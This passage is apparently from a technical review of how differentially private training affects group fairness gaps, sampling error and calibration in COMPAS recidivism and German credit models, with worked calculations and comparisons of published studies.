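| COMPAS with five features, s = 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The shift also grows with the length of a person's feature vector. *On the Impact of Output Perturbation on Fairness in Binary Linear Classification* proves that the effect on group fairness therefore depends on the distribution of margins divided by that length.

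A group with many members near the cutoff therefore has a larger q, and when q differs between groups, the gaps do not have to shrink together. If q were 0.5 for Black defendants and 0.2 for white defendants, the accuracy gap would more than double, from 0.03 to 0.065. The demographic parity gap would still fall from 0.24 to 0.16, and the equalized odds gap from 0.21 to 0.18, so a study that reported only those two gaps would not show the harm from the wider accuracy gap.

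The changes are also correlated, because output perturbation draws one noise vector per model, which shifts people with similar features in the same direction. A single run may flag nearly everyone or almost nobody. The coin-flip formulas describe each group's average rates over many runs, and any one model's rates can be quite different.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly stable model has gaps that an analyst can only estimate, because a test set contains a limited number of people. If both groups have a true accuracy of a and contribute n₁ and n₂ test records, the 95 per cent margin of error on the accuracy gap is

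1.96 × √(a(1 − a)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

A test set made from a fifth of the German file has 200 borrowers. The usual but mislabelled division by sex puts 62 of them in the smaller group and 138 in the larger. At 75 per cent accuracy, the margin of error on the accuracy gap between the groups is ±0.13. Naidu tests on 30 per cent of the 6,172-row COMPAS file, or 1,852 people, and compares Black defendants with everyone else, two groups of nearly equal size. The margin there is about ±0.04, so an accuracy gap of 0.03 would be indistinguishable from zero.

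Measures that use only some of a group's members are less precise. In the table below, the German credit figures are for a hypothetical model that flags half of the bad loans and 15 per cent of the good ones in both groups. The COMPAS figures use the rates from the coin-flip example and two groups of 926 people.

| Difference between groups in | German credit, 200 test rows | COMPAS, 1,852 test rows |
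|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ±0.13 | ±0.04 |
| Share predicted positive | ±0.13 | ±0.04 |
| False positive rate | ±0.13 | ±0.06 |
| True positive rate | ±0.27 | ±0.07 |
| Share of positive predictions that prove correct | ±0.29 | ±0.07 |

The German true positive rates are imprecise because the smaller group contains only about 19 bad loans. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) found the same pattern in models that predict occupations. With little data, the demographic parity gap varied less than the gaps in true positive rate or predictive parity, so the paper recommends it for small datasets. That is poor advice for a privacy study, because the demographic parity gap shrinks when noise ruins the model.

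Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, repeatedly drew test sets of 50 to 200 people from larger ones. Many of the estimated gaps in true positive rate were two or three times too large, and a sizeable share had the wrong sign. In a simulation where the smaller group made up 20 per cent of the data, they needed at least 96,000 labelled records to measure a gap of 0.05 to within 0.01. Measuring the accuracy gap in the German data to within 0.02 would take about 8,400 test records, more than eight times as many as the whole file contains.

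The problem also arises outside benchmarks. In a case study of juvenile recidivism, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found some test groups too small to support any confident statement about fairness, even after excluding the very smallest. The paper concludes that the number of people from a group in the test set matters at least as much as the number in the training set. With private training, however, moving people from the training set to the test set increases the noise added to the model. Testing on half of the German credit data would cut the margin of error on the accuracy gap from 0.13 to 0.08, but the noise vector added by output perturbation would be 1.6 times as long because fewer people would remain for training.

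### Gaps that appear by chance

Most studies report gaps as absolute values, which makes them too large on average. If two groups have exactly the same accuracy, the measured difference is above zero in some samples and below it in others, but its absolute value never averages out. For the German test set, the average would be 0.05. The equalized odds gap is worse, because it takes the larger of two such values. If its true value were zero, its average would be

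√(2/π) × √(s₁² + s₂²) = 0.12,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the differences in true and false positive rates, 0.14 and 0.065.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common summaries of differences between groups have this upward bias. In their example on the Adult data, differences that seemed statistically significant were no longer significant after correcting for the bias. The bias is greatest for small groups, such as those defined by both race and sex.

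In a privacy study, this bias can also create an effect that isn't there. Suppose the difference in accuracy averages zero for both models, but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the ordinary model and 0.08 for the private one. The average absolute gap would be 0.016 for the ordinary model and 0.064 for the private one. Averaging the signed difference, always subtracting the same group's accuracy, avoids this error. The spread still matters because an agency deploys one model, and whichever group that model happens to disfavour gets less accurate predictions.

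A common way to show uncertainty is the bootstrap, which recalculates a gap on many random resamples of the test set. Lum and colleagues found that its intervals often miss the true value because resampling adds variation that inflates the gap further. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns against using the bootstrap on extremely small samples. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) offers a test called MATCH to check whether a small group's score is meaningful or could be due to sampling.

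Ji and colleagues describe a simple alternative for a single rate. They first treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the test results. If a model flags 9 of 19 bad loans, the true positive rate probably lies between about 0.27 and 0.68. To get an interval for a gap between two groups, the analyst draws many values from each group's updated distribution and subtracts one group's values from the other's.

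### Comparing the models on the same people

The change in a gap is easier to measure than the gap itself, provided both models make predictions for the same test records. Whenever two yes-or-no predictions differ, one is right and the other wrong, and people on whom the models agree contribute nothing to the change in accuracy. If the models disagree on a share d of each group, the margin on the change in the accuracy gap is at most about

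1.96 × √(d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

| Share of predictions that differ | German credit, 200 test rows | COMPAS, 1,852 test rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±0.09 | ±0.03 |
| 30% | ±0.16 | ±0.05 |
| Models tested on separate people | ±0.18 | ±0.06 |

With mild noise, the comparison on COMPAS is fairly precise. On German credit, a single test could detect privacy's effect on the accuracy gap only if that effect were about 9 points or larger.

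### Setting up the test

An analyst should choose the filters, groups, fairness measures and cutoff before seeing any results. Otherwise the analyst could easily, even unintentionally, pick the cutoff that makes the private model look best. Naidu uses 0.50 for every privacy budget. A cutoff based on the costs of errors is easier to justify, and the German file's cost table implies 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. If a court or lender can act on only a fixed number of cases, the analyst can instead flag the same share of people with each model. This prevents a private model from appearing fair by flagging nobody, but it compares models at the same flagging rate rather than the same cutoff, so the study should state which rule it used.

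Both the ordinary and the private model need tuning. Demelius and colleagues compared a tuned ordinary model with two private models, one that reused the ordinary model's settings and one that was tuned separately. The first comparison shows what happens when a developer turns on privacy and changes little else, while the second comes closer to isolating the effect of privacy itself. Tuning should not use the test records.

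The comparison should also include predictors that ignore the data, such as a coin flip or a constant prediction of "no". Researchers rarely include them. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of methods for reducing unfairness, found random baselines in 13 of 308 experiments and constant baselines in only four publications.

Chen et al. use a more demanding baseline called Fairea. It replaces 10, 20, and so on up to 100 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions with the majority answer, and records the accuracy and the gap each time. In the COMPAS example, replacing every prediction with "no" lowers accuracy from 0.65 to 0.54 and the equalized odds gap from 0.21 to 0. A private model with an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.15 would look fairer than the original score, but replacing 44 per cent of the original predictions with "no" would give the same accuracy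 and a gap of 0.12. Fairea does not work for the accuracy gap, since always answering "no" can widen it.

### Repeating the test

Two private models trained on the same records differ because the noise differs, and two test sets give different results because they contain different people. To separate these effects, an analyst can draw several random splits of the file and train K models with different random seeds on each. The variance within a split measures training noise. The variance of the splits' averages, minus the training variance divided by K, measures the effect of changing the people. With 10 seeds per split, a standard deviation of 0.03 within splits and 0.025 between their averages, the second effect is

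√(0.025² − 0.03²/10) = 0.023.

The ordinary model needs the same treatment because it is unstable too. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measures this instability with self-consistency, the chance that two models trained in the same way on different samples agree about a person. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports a self-consistency of 0.5 for about 20 per cent of the predictions that random forests (averages of many decision trees) make on COMPAS, which means those predictions are in effect random even without noise added for privacy.

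Repeating the training runs makes the average fairness gap more precise only for the people already in the dataset. In Naidu's ordinary models on COMPAS, the demographic parity gap has a standard deviation of 0.018 across 50 seeds, so its average has a margin of ±0.005. But all the runs draw on the same 6,172 defendants, and for a claim about similar defendants elsewhere the margin is about ±0.02. Redrawing the test set alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.019, which suggests that most of the variation across seeds comes from who was in the test set and very little from training.

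The significance tests of Demelius and colleagues have the same limit. They compare five runs of each model on one set of test records, so a significant result means that further runs would probably show the same difference for those people, but it does not account for the choice of people. The main comparison also includes 65 tests of gaps between groups and does not adjust for the number of tests. If privacy had no effect, about three would be significant by chance. Demelius and colleagues found 29, which is too many to dismiss as chance, but any one of them could be a false positive.

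### Reporting the counts

For every model, a study should publish the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each group. Readers can then calculate any of the measures and their margins of error, and recognise a model that flags nobody. The study should give both the average and the spread of each count over all runs.

If the test records are confidential, exact counts could reveal something about the people in them. The confusion table for two groups has eight cells, and each person falls into only one, so an agency can publish one model's table at ε = 1 by adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to each cell. For a group with 19 bad loans, this adds an error of about 0.07 to the true positive rate, compared with a standard error of about 0.12 from sampling. To publish tables for many models at the same total ε, the agency would have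 to add more noise to each one.

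## Accuracy and error gaps measured after private training

In experiments on the COMPAS data, a private model with suitable settings is generally nearly as accurate as an ordinary one, unless the privacy budget is very small. The results for gaps between groups conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in training settings and choice of measure, and some comes from groups that are too small to measure. Few usable figures exist for lending.

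### COMPAS by race as the privacy budget shrinks

Naidu trained a small neural network with DP-SGD on 70 per cent of the 6,172-row file and tested it on the rest, with 50 random seeds for each privacy budget. The inputs were age, prior offences, juvenile offences and the degree of the charge. The groups compared were Black defendants and everyone else.

| ε | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
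|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.682 | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 0.679 | 0.229 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 0.679 | 0.229 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.224 | 0.237 |
| 0.1 | 0.590 | 0.127 | 0.134 |

The results change very little between ε = 10 and ε = 0.5. Switching from ordinary training to ε = 10 lowers the demographic parity gap by 0.013, while reducing ε from 10 to 0.5 lowers it by only another 0.005. The clipping limit was the same at every ε and only the noise increased as ε fell, so clipping probably explains most of the initial 0.013 drop.

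At ε = 0.1 both gaps fall by nearly half, apparently because the private model behaves as if coin flips had replaced nearly half of its predictions. The demographic parity gap shrinks to 52 per cent of its original size, which under the coin-flip model implies that the share of predictions replaced, q, is about 0.47. Accuracy should then be about 0.596, and the measured value is 0.590, with a margin of 0.012 for variation between runs. If the noise had instead changed the same share of predictions to "no", accuracy would have been about 0.617, which is outside that margin.

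The coin-flip model fits less well at ε = 0.5. The small fall in the gap implies a q of 0.07 and an accuracy of 0.669, but the trained model's accuracy was 0.675. Predictions near the cutoff probably account for the difference. Changing them barely lowers accuracy, because either answer is right about half the time.

Naidu reports the difference between training and test accuracy for each group, but not the accuracies themselves. The sweep therefore cannot show whether Black defendants lost more accuracy than others.

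The stability above ε = 0.1 is also specific to this dataset. On the Adult income data, with the same network and settings, the equalized odds gap between men and women rose from 0.136 without privacy to between 0.209 and 0.222 for ε from 0.5 to 10, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. At ε = 0.1, accuracy dropped to 0.751, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. The gap still widened to 0.253, whereas random guessing would have narrowed it.

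### Equal losses of accuracy with unequal errors

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, split the COMPAS results by both race and outcome. They trained neural networks with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and private random forests at several privacy budgets, using the same settings as for the ordinary models. The table gives the change in the percentage of correct predictions from the ordinary model to the private one. The last two columns are calculated from the others, using base rates of 39 per cent for white defendants and 49 per cent for everyone else.

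| Private model | No new arrest, white | No new arrest, others | New arrest, white | New arrest, others | All white | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ε = 8 | +8.6 | −2.9 | −26.3 | −7.6 | −5 | −5 |
| Random forest, ε = 5 | +9.6 | +8.8 | −27.8 | −30.8 | −5 | −11 |
| Random forest, ε = 3 | +9.7 | +11.2 | −29.1 | −32.4 | −5 | −10 |

(The paper labels the people with a new arrest "favorable". It describes the white members of that group as underrepresented, which fits only if the label means rearrest, since white defendants with a new arrest are the smallest of the four groups.)

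Private training lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 5 points for both white defendants and the others, so an audit of the accuracy gap alone would show no unequal loss. The error rates, however, changed differently for the two groups. Among defendants with a new arrest, the share that the model identified fell by 26 points for white defendants, to below 5 per cent, and by 8 points for the others. The false positive rate fell by 9 points for white defendants and rose by 3 points for the others. Ordinary models trained on this dataset usually have higher true and false positive rates for the other defendants. If the non-private version of this network did too, private training widened both gaps.

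The forests failed in another way, by predicting "no" far more often for both groups. This lowers accuracy more in the group with more new arrests. However, the group with the larger drop was not always the same. In another set of forests from the same paper, the share of correct predictions among people with a new arrest fell by 37 points for white defendants and 30 for the others, the reverse of the order in the table.

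Naidu's network hardly changed at ε = 5 or 10, whereas this one largely stopped identifying white defendants who had a new arrest at ε = 8. The privacy budgets are similar, so they probably don't explain the difference. The two studies used different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes, and neither tuned its settings for private training.

### Reused settings and the model that answers "no"

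Demelius and colleagues tested the effect of settings directly, on six datasets at ε = 5. For COMPAS, where they compared men and women, they searched 128 combinations of settings for the ordinary network and 384 for the private one. They also trained a private network with the ordinary network's best settings, tuning only the clipping limit.

| COMPAS by sex | Ordinary, tuned | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned |
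|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.653 | 0.546 | 0.648 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.049 | 0.115 | 0.027 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.264 | 0.050 | 0.270 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.244 | 0.073 | 0.285 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.036 | Undefined | 0.076 |

With reused settings, the accuracy gap more than doubled, while the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps fell almost to zero. The predictive parity gap was undefined because the model predicted only "no". A model that always gives the same answer produces this pattern, and readers can check this against the base rates in the paper's appendix.

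The appendix reports that 48 per cent of all defendants and 50 per cent of men had a new arrest. For women, it gives 29 per cent with a new arrest and 61 per cent without, which do not add up to 100. Women make up 18 per cent of the defendants, so the other figures imply that 29 is a misprint for 39. Predicting no new arrest for everyone would then be right for 52 per cent of all defendants, with an accuracy gap between women and men of 0.11, compared with 0.115 for the private model.

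Its accuracy of 0.546 is slightly too high for a constant answer, and a demographic parity gap of 0.050 means that at least some of the five runs still flagged people. The replacement formula accounts for this. The demographic parity gap shrank to 19 per cent of its original size, as it would if "no" had replaced 81 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions. Accuracy would then be

0.19 × 0.653 + 0.81 × 0.52 = 0.545,

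almost exactly the measured value. With the worst clipping limit instead of the best, the same calculation gives 0.530, and the measured accuracy was also 0.530. The accuracy gaps fit less closely. The formula predicts at most 0.10 and 0.11, against measured gaps of 0.115 and 0.133, perhaps because the test set's base rates differ from those of the whole file.

The wider accuracy gap therefore comes mostly from the difference in base rates between men and women. The private model had learned very little about either group. Demelius and colleagues found that, across all the settings they tried on COMPAS, larger accuracy gaps went with lower overall accuracy, as one would expect if many of the models had learned equally little.

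Reusing the ordinary model's settings widened the equalized odds gap when the researchers chose those settings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With the settings that gave the ordinary model its best AUC, the private model's AUC was 0.689, close to the ordinary model's 0.698, but its equalized odds gap was 0.388, compared with 0.288 for the ordinary model with those settings. On the same file and at the same ε, reusing settings chosen by a different measure shrank the gap to 0.07.

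With the settings that gave the ordinary model its best accuracy, private training significantly lowered accuracy on all six datasets. It widened the accuracy gap on COMPAS, Adult, face photographs and handwritten digits, but not on the law student records or the US employment data.

### Whether tuning removes the harm

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* that bad settings cause most of the unfairness in private models. They object that most earlier researchers reused an ordinary model's settings for private training, which made the private models much worse than the ones they were compared with. They instead searched separately for the best ordinary and the best private network on five datasets, judging both by AUC. They grouped people by every combination of sex and race in each dataset and measured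 each gap as the difference between the best and the worst group.

| COMPAS by sex and race | Ordinary, tuned | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.686 |
| AUC gap | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.082 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.510 | 0.332 | 0.369 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.559 | 0.391 | 0.373 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.317 |

The tuned private network ranked defendants almost as well as the ordinary one, and every gap was smaller. The private model's demographic parity gap was smaller than the ordinary model's on all five datasets, its equalized odds gap on four, and its AUC and predictive parity gaps on three each. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD does not systematically widen differences between groups. They suggest that clipping and noise may act as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting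 accidental patterns in its training data.

This is good evidence that tuning restores the model's predictive power. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because three of the four gaps depend on the cutoff and AUC does not. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but nobody would exceed the cutoff of 0.50, so the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps would fall to zero. The tuned private model may have smaller gaps because it flagged fewer people. Accuracy and the share predicted positive in each group would help show whether it did. In the table, the network with reused settings has an AUC of 0.535, which is close to chance, yet its demographic parity gap is smaller than the tuned network's.

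Small groups are another problem. The researchers kept every combination of sex and race because real agencies will have small groups in their files. But the gap between the best and worst of many groups usually depends on the smallest ones, whose rates vary most by chance. On Adult, the tuned private model's equalized odds gap averaged 0.8000 over ten runs with a standard deviation of zero, which suggests a handful of people determined it.

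Demelius and colleagues reanalysed the published averages with significance tests. Reusing settings significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets. On COMPAS, it did not significantly widen any of the four gaps, and tuning improved only the AUC gap. Tuning therefore had less harm to remove than the paper assumes.

In their experiments, tuning always improved the private model's accuracy, but it did not reliably improve fairness. On COMPAS, tuning brought the private model's accuracy gap below the ordinary model's. On face photographs, the accuracy gap between people with and without glasses was 0.054 without privacy, 0.091 with reused settings and 0.093 after tuning. On the US employment data, tuning improved none of the fairness measures.

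Even on COMPAS, a narrower accuracy gap came with a wider equalized odds gap (0.285 against 0.244) and a predictive parity gap about twice as large (0.076 against 0.036). The significance test of Demelius and colleagues, applied to these averages, gives p-values of about 0.015 and 0.03. Variation between runs would not easily explain either increase, but five runs on a single test set provide little evidence about other defendants.

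The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that reused settings can leave a private COMPAS model nearly useless, and that tuning makes it almost as good as a non-private one. In Demelius and colleagues' experiments, private models tuned for accuracy also had more consistent accuracy gaps than those with reused settings. An agency should therefore tune its private model, but it still has to measure the gaps afterwards.

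### The privacy cost of tuning

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues, unusually, include the privacy loss from tuning in the ε they report. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. Each record was therefore used in four training runs, each with ε = 5, for a total of 20. They added 2 for searching among settings and 5 for training the final model, which gives ε = 27.

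At ε = 27, one person's record can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 500 billion, so the formal guarantee is practically worthless. The researchers also set δ to 1/n, which in the worst case exposes one person on average. The true ε may be higher than 27, because the 2 counted for the search relies on a theorem about randomised searches, whereas the paper elsewhere calls its search exhaustive. The listed settings allow 864 private combinations, and adding their full privacy budgets would give a total in the thousands.

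In the comparison with reused settings on COMPAS, the untuned private model had the whole privacy budget of 27 for its single training run. It still did far worse than the tuned model, whose final run had only 5, so good settings mattered more than a much larger budget.

Demelius and colleagues trained both private models with ε = 5, which did not include the privacy leakage from the hyperparameter search. They acknowledge this and cite evidence that actual leakage from tuning is much smaller than the theoretical bounds. They also argue that a private search would be less likely to find the best settings but should lead to similar conclusions, because private models with similar accuracy had similar accuracy gaps.

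An agency could tune on a public dataset, such as COMPAS, and train only once on its own records, so that tuning uses none of the privacy budget for its confidential data. But the best settings depend on the dataset's size and features, so they may not transfer well to an agency with many more records.

### Keeping the gradient's direction

Demelius and colleagues also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, an adaptive method that Esipova and colleagues designed to preserve the gradient's direction. On COMPAS, it performed much like ordinary DP-SGD in most settings, and sometimes worse. After tuning, the two methods had accuracies of 0.646 and 0.648 and accuracy gaps of 0.026 and 0.027. Ordinary DP-SGD had a higher AUC (0.704 versus 0.692).

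The method narrowed accuracy gaps more on images. On handwritten digits with few 8s, it cut the gap between 2s and 8s from 0.363 to 0.256 after tuning, though the ordinary model's gap was only 0.088. On face photographs, it cut the gap from 0.093 to 0.080.

These results suggest that changes in gradient direction matter less on COMPAS than on the digits. When reused settings leave a model predicting "no" for nearly everyone, the failure affects both sexes, and preserving the gradient's direction may not be enough to fix it. With these settings, DPSGD-Global-Adapt raised accuracy only from 0.546 to 0.559.

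### Private training on credit data

The studies by Naidu, by Demelius and colleagues, and by Santana de Oliveira and colleagues all use the Adult income data, but none includes loan data. Suleymanov and colleagues use German credit, divided by age and by the mislabelled sex column, but their main results on private training cover COMPAS, a medical survey and a bank's marketing campaign. Published figures on how private training changes group error rates in German credit are scarce, and the dataset is too small for new experiments to fill the gap.

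A rough calculation shows how far the German credit dataset is from being large enough. In the earlier example of output perturbation at ε = 1, the noise in effect replaced between 22 and 64 per cent of predictions with coin flips, depending on the borrower. Suppose the average is 40 per cent, and the ordinary model is right for 77 per cent of one group and 72 per cent of the other. The groups would lose 10.8 and 8.8 points of accuracy, a difference of 2 points. With 200 test borrowers, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, even when both models make predictions for the same people. Detecting the difference would take roughly 9,000 test borrowers, but the whole dataset has only 1,000. The private model would also be useless, because its overall accuracy would fall from 75 to 65 per cent, while predicting "good" for everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time.

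The Taiwan credit card data is more promising. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) trained models with DP-SGD on a credit dataset of the same size (30,000 records), with sex as the protected attribute. But it mainly examines whether some groups remain more exposed to privacy attacks than others, rather than whether they lose more accuracy.

As a rough guide, the output perturbation formula implies that with 24,000 training records, 50 features, ε = 1 and the same regularisation as before, the noise would shift a borrower's log-odds of default by only about 0.06, compared with 1.8 in German credit. A predicted probability of 0.45 would then almost never cross a cutoff of 0.50. A large unequal accuracy loss in an experiment with this much data would more likely come from clipping or poor settings than from the amount of noise.

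Such failures can also occur with large datasets. The bank marketing data covers 30,448 customers, and the task is to predict who will accept a savings product, which few do. When Suleymanov and colleagues trained a model on this data using DP-SGD at ε = 8 and the ordinary network's settings, the share of accepting customers it identified fell by 49 percentage points among people under 25 and by 44 points among older customers. Loan defaults can be just as rare, as in Give Me Some Credit, so a private credit model could fail in the same way.

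## Checking calibration group by group

A private model can rank people correctly and make the same yes-or-no predictions as an ordinary model, but still give them the wrong probabilities. That matters whenever a court or lender uses the probability itself, for instance to price a loan or to apply a cutoff other than 0.50. Calibration needs its own test because accuracy, error rates and AUC do not show whether about 20 per cent of the people given a predicted risk of 20 per cent go on to reoffend or default.

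### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two heart disease risk models on 2 million British patients. The models had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776), but the second overestimated risk. At a cutoff of 20 per cent, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

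Something similar can happen in private training. One network that Demelius and colleagues trained on the Adult income data, with reused settings and the worst clipping limit, had an AUC of 0.81 but made no positive predictions. About a quarter of the people in the data earn more than $50,000, and a calibrated model that ranked them this well would give some of them a probability above 0.50.

### Calibration error and slope

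To calculate the expected calibration error, an analyst sorts n people by predicted probability and divides them into bins. If bin m holds nₘ people, the error is

Σ (nₘ/n) × |observed share with the outcome − average predicted probability|,

where the sum runs over the bins. Studies of image and text models usually compare the probability of the predicted class with the share of correct predictions, but the idea is the same.

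For the 300 invented defendants, the calibration error is zero overall, but 0.06 in group A and 0.12 in group B.

The calibration slope b and intercept a come from fitting

true log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

to the test outcomes. Ideally a is 0 and b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too close to the middle. Calibration error does not distinguish between the two.

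Measured calibration error is also too large on average in small groups, because chance alone makes the observed share in a bin differ from the predicted share. The next table uses the test sets from earlier sections and assumes ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model and an average p(1 − p) of 0.2.

| Test group | People | People per bin | Average calibration error by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
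| German credit, smaller group | 62 | 6 | 0.14 |
| German credit, larger group | 138 | 14 | 0.10 |
| COMPAS, women | 333 | 33 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, men | 1,519 | 152 | 0.03 |

A study of COMPAS could therefore report that a model is twice as badly calibrated for women as for men even though it is perfectly calibrated for both.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a detailed calibration curve. The German file contains only 300 bad loans, so two groups could not both have 200 even if the analyst tested on every record. For small datasets, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the calibration slope and intercept.

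Even the slope is imprecise in a small group. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* estimated a slope from 160 women, 23 of whom had the condition, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 1.09. In the smaller German test group, a slope of 2 for a model with an AUC of 0.75 would have a margin of roughly ±1.2, so the interval would include the ideal value of 1.

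### How clipping distorts probabilities

*On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Wang and Long, 2021) compared the calibration error of ordinary and differentially private neural networks.

| Task | Ordinary | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with global clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), ε = 1.96 | 13.9% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Handwritten digits, ε = 2.32 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

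The private photograph model was right 47.6 per cent of the time, but the paper gives its confidence as 75.3 per cent. If that is the average confidence, the calibration error must be at least 27.7 percentage points, so the reported 20.0 per cent cannot have been calculated from the same predictions.

Bu and colleagues attribute poor calibration to clipping. They prove that, in the limit of very small steps, clipping affects the path of training but noise does not. Their remedy, global clipping, scales all gradients equally, like the method of Esipova and colleagues, but discards any above a second, higher limit. On the photographs, it lowered accuracy to 43.5 per cent. It could also harm a group with long gradients, because the model would learn nothing from people whose gradients were discarded.

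Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, found the same overconfidence in larger models at ε = 8. On photographs of food, private training lowered accuracy from 82 to 76 per cent and raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.15. On CIFAR-10, the error rose only from 0.079 to 0.090. When they stopped ordinary training early to match the accuracy of private models on a text task, the ordinary models were still better calibrated. Training with noise but no clipping gave a low calibration error. In a logistic regression with two features, raising the clipping limit from 0.1 to 10 at the same ε hardly changed accuracy but greatly improved calibration.

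A small calculation shows why clipping can make a model overconfident. Suppose 100 people have identical features, with a feature vector of length 1, and 80 of them have the outcome. Ordinary training settles where the two sides' gradients balance,

80(1 − p) = 20p,

which gives the correct probability of 0.80. With a clipping limit of 0.1, the 20 people without the outcome can contribute at most 0.1 each. The balance becomes 80(1 − p) = 20 × 0.1, so p is 0.975. Clipping weakens the large gradients that would normally correct an overconfident prediction.

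Short training can have the opposite effect. If a logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero, every prediction starts at 0.50. Apart from noise, each step then moves the weights by at most the learning rate times the clipping limit. On 4,320 COMPAS records, 20 passes in batches of 256 take about 340 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a clipping limit of 0.1, the weight vector can reach a length of only 0.34, so a person whose feature vector has length 1 could get a predicted probability of at most about 0.58.

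### How noise distorts probabilities

Adding noise to the finished weights tends to make predictions too extreme, because it spreads out the log-odds without adding information. In the German credit example, output perturbation at ε = 1 shifted a borrower's log-odds by about 1.8. If the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 and the shifts are unrelated to them, the calibration slope falls to about 0.2. In the five-feature COMPAS model, where the shift was 0.11, the slope stays close to 1.

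Clipping therefore probably matters more in large datasets, and noise could matter more in the German credit data. Both effects can differ between groups because they depend on people's features and outcomes. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) measured calibration on handwritten digits at three privacy budgets. As DP-SGD's accuracy rose from 94.0 to 97.5 per cent, its calibration error fell from 3.4 to 2.3 per cent. A method that adjusts clipping during training lowered those errors to 3.0 and 2.0 per cent, a much smaller improvement than Bu and colleagues reported for their method.

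### A lending cutoff applied to the wrong probabilities

Suppose private training halves every borrower's log-odds and changes nothing else. The calibration intercept is then 0 and the slope is 2. A true risk of 80 per cent has log-odds of 1.39, which become 0.69, so the model predicts 67 per cent. The borrowers stay in the same order and nobody crosses 0.50, so AUC is unchanged, as are accuracy and all the error rates at that cutoff.

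The lender, however, uses the German file's costs, which imply a cutoff of 1/6. A borrower at that cutoff has predicted odds of 1/5. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, so the borrower's true odds are 1/25 and the true risk is 1/26, just under 4 per cent.

| True risk of default | Predicted risk | Lender's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | Accept | Accept |
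| 4% | 17% | Refuse | Accept |
| 10% | 25% | Refuse | Accept |
| 30% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |

The lender would refuse everyone whose true risk exceeds about 4 per cent. Refusing a borrower with a true risk of 10 per cent has an expected cost of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for accepting them. If private training affected only one group this way, creditworthy members of that group would lose access to loans, and a fairness test at a cutoff of 0.50 would show no change.

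Overconfidence causes the reverse mistake. In the clipping example with a limit of 0.1, the model would predict a risk of about 7 per cent for a borrower whose true risk is 40 per cent, and the lender would approve a loan with an expected cost of 2.

### One correction for everyone

Temperature scaling corrects the log-odds by dividing them all by one number. Here, dividing by 0.5 restores every probability exactly. Platt scaling also adjusts the intercept. Zhang and colleagues fitted both corrections with DP-SGD on a tenth of the records, kept out of the main training. Across seven image and text tasks, the corrections reduced calibration error by a factor of 3.1 on average, with little loss of accuracy. Temperature scaling worked almost equally well with and without privacy noise.

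Using separate records also saves privacy budget. Each person affects either the model or the correction, so if both steps satisfy ε = 1, the whole procedure does too. If the same people were in both steps, the total would be ε = 2.

But a shared correction cannot remove a difference between groups. In the invented table, the average is already right, so the best shared correction changes nothing and leaves both groups miscalibrated.

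Fitting one recalibration slope to both groups can even harm a group that was already calibrated. Suppose private training halves the log-odds in group B but leaves group A calibrated, and the groups have equal sizes and similar spreads of true risk. Group A needs a slope of 1 and group B a slope of 2. The best shared slope is about 1.2, which makes group A's predictions too extreme and undercorrects group B's. It falls well below the midpoint because group B's compressed scores vary less and so have less influence on the fit.

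| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk before correction, true risk 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Predicted risk after shared correction | 84% | 70% |
| Highest true risk the lender accepts before correction | 17% | 4% |
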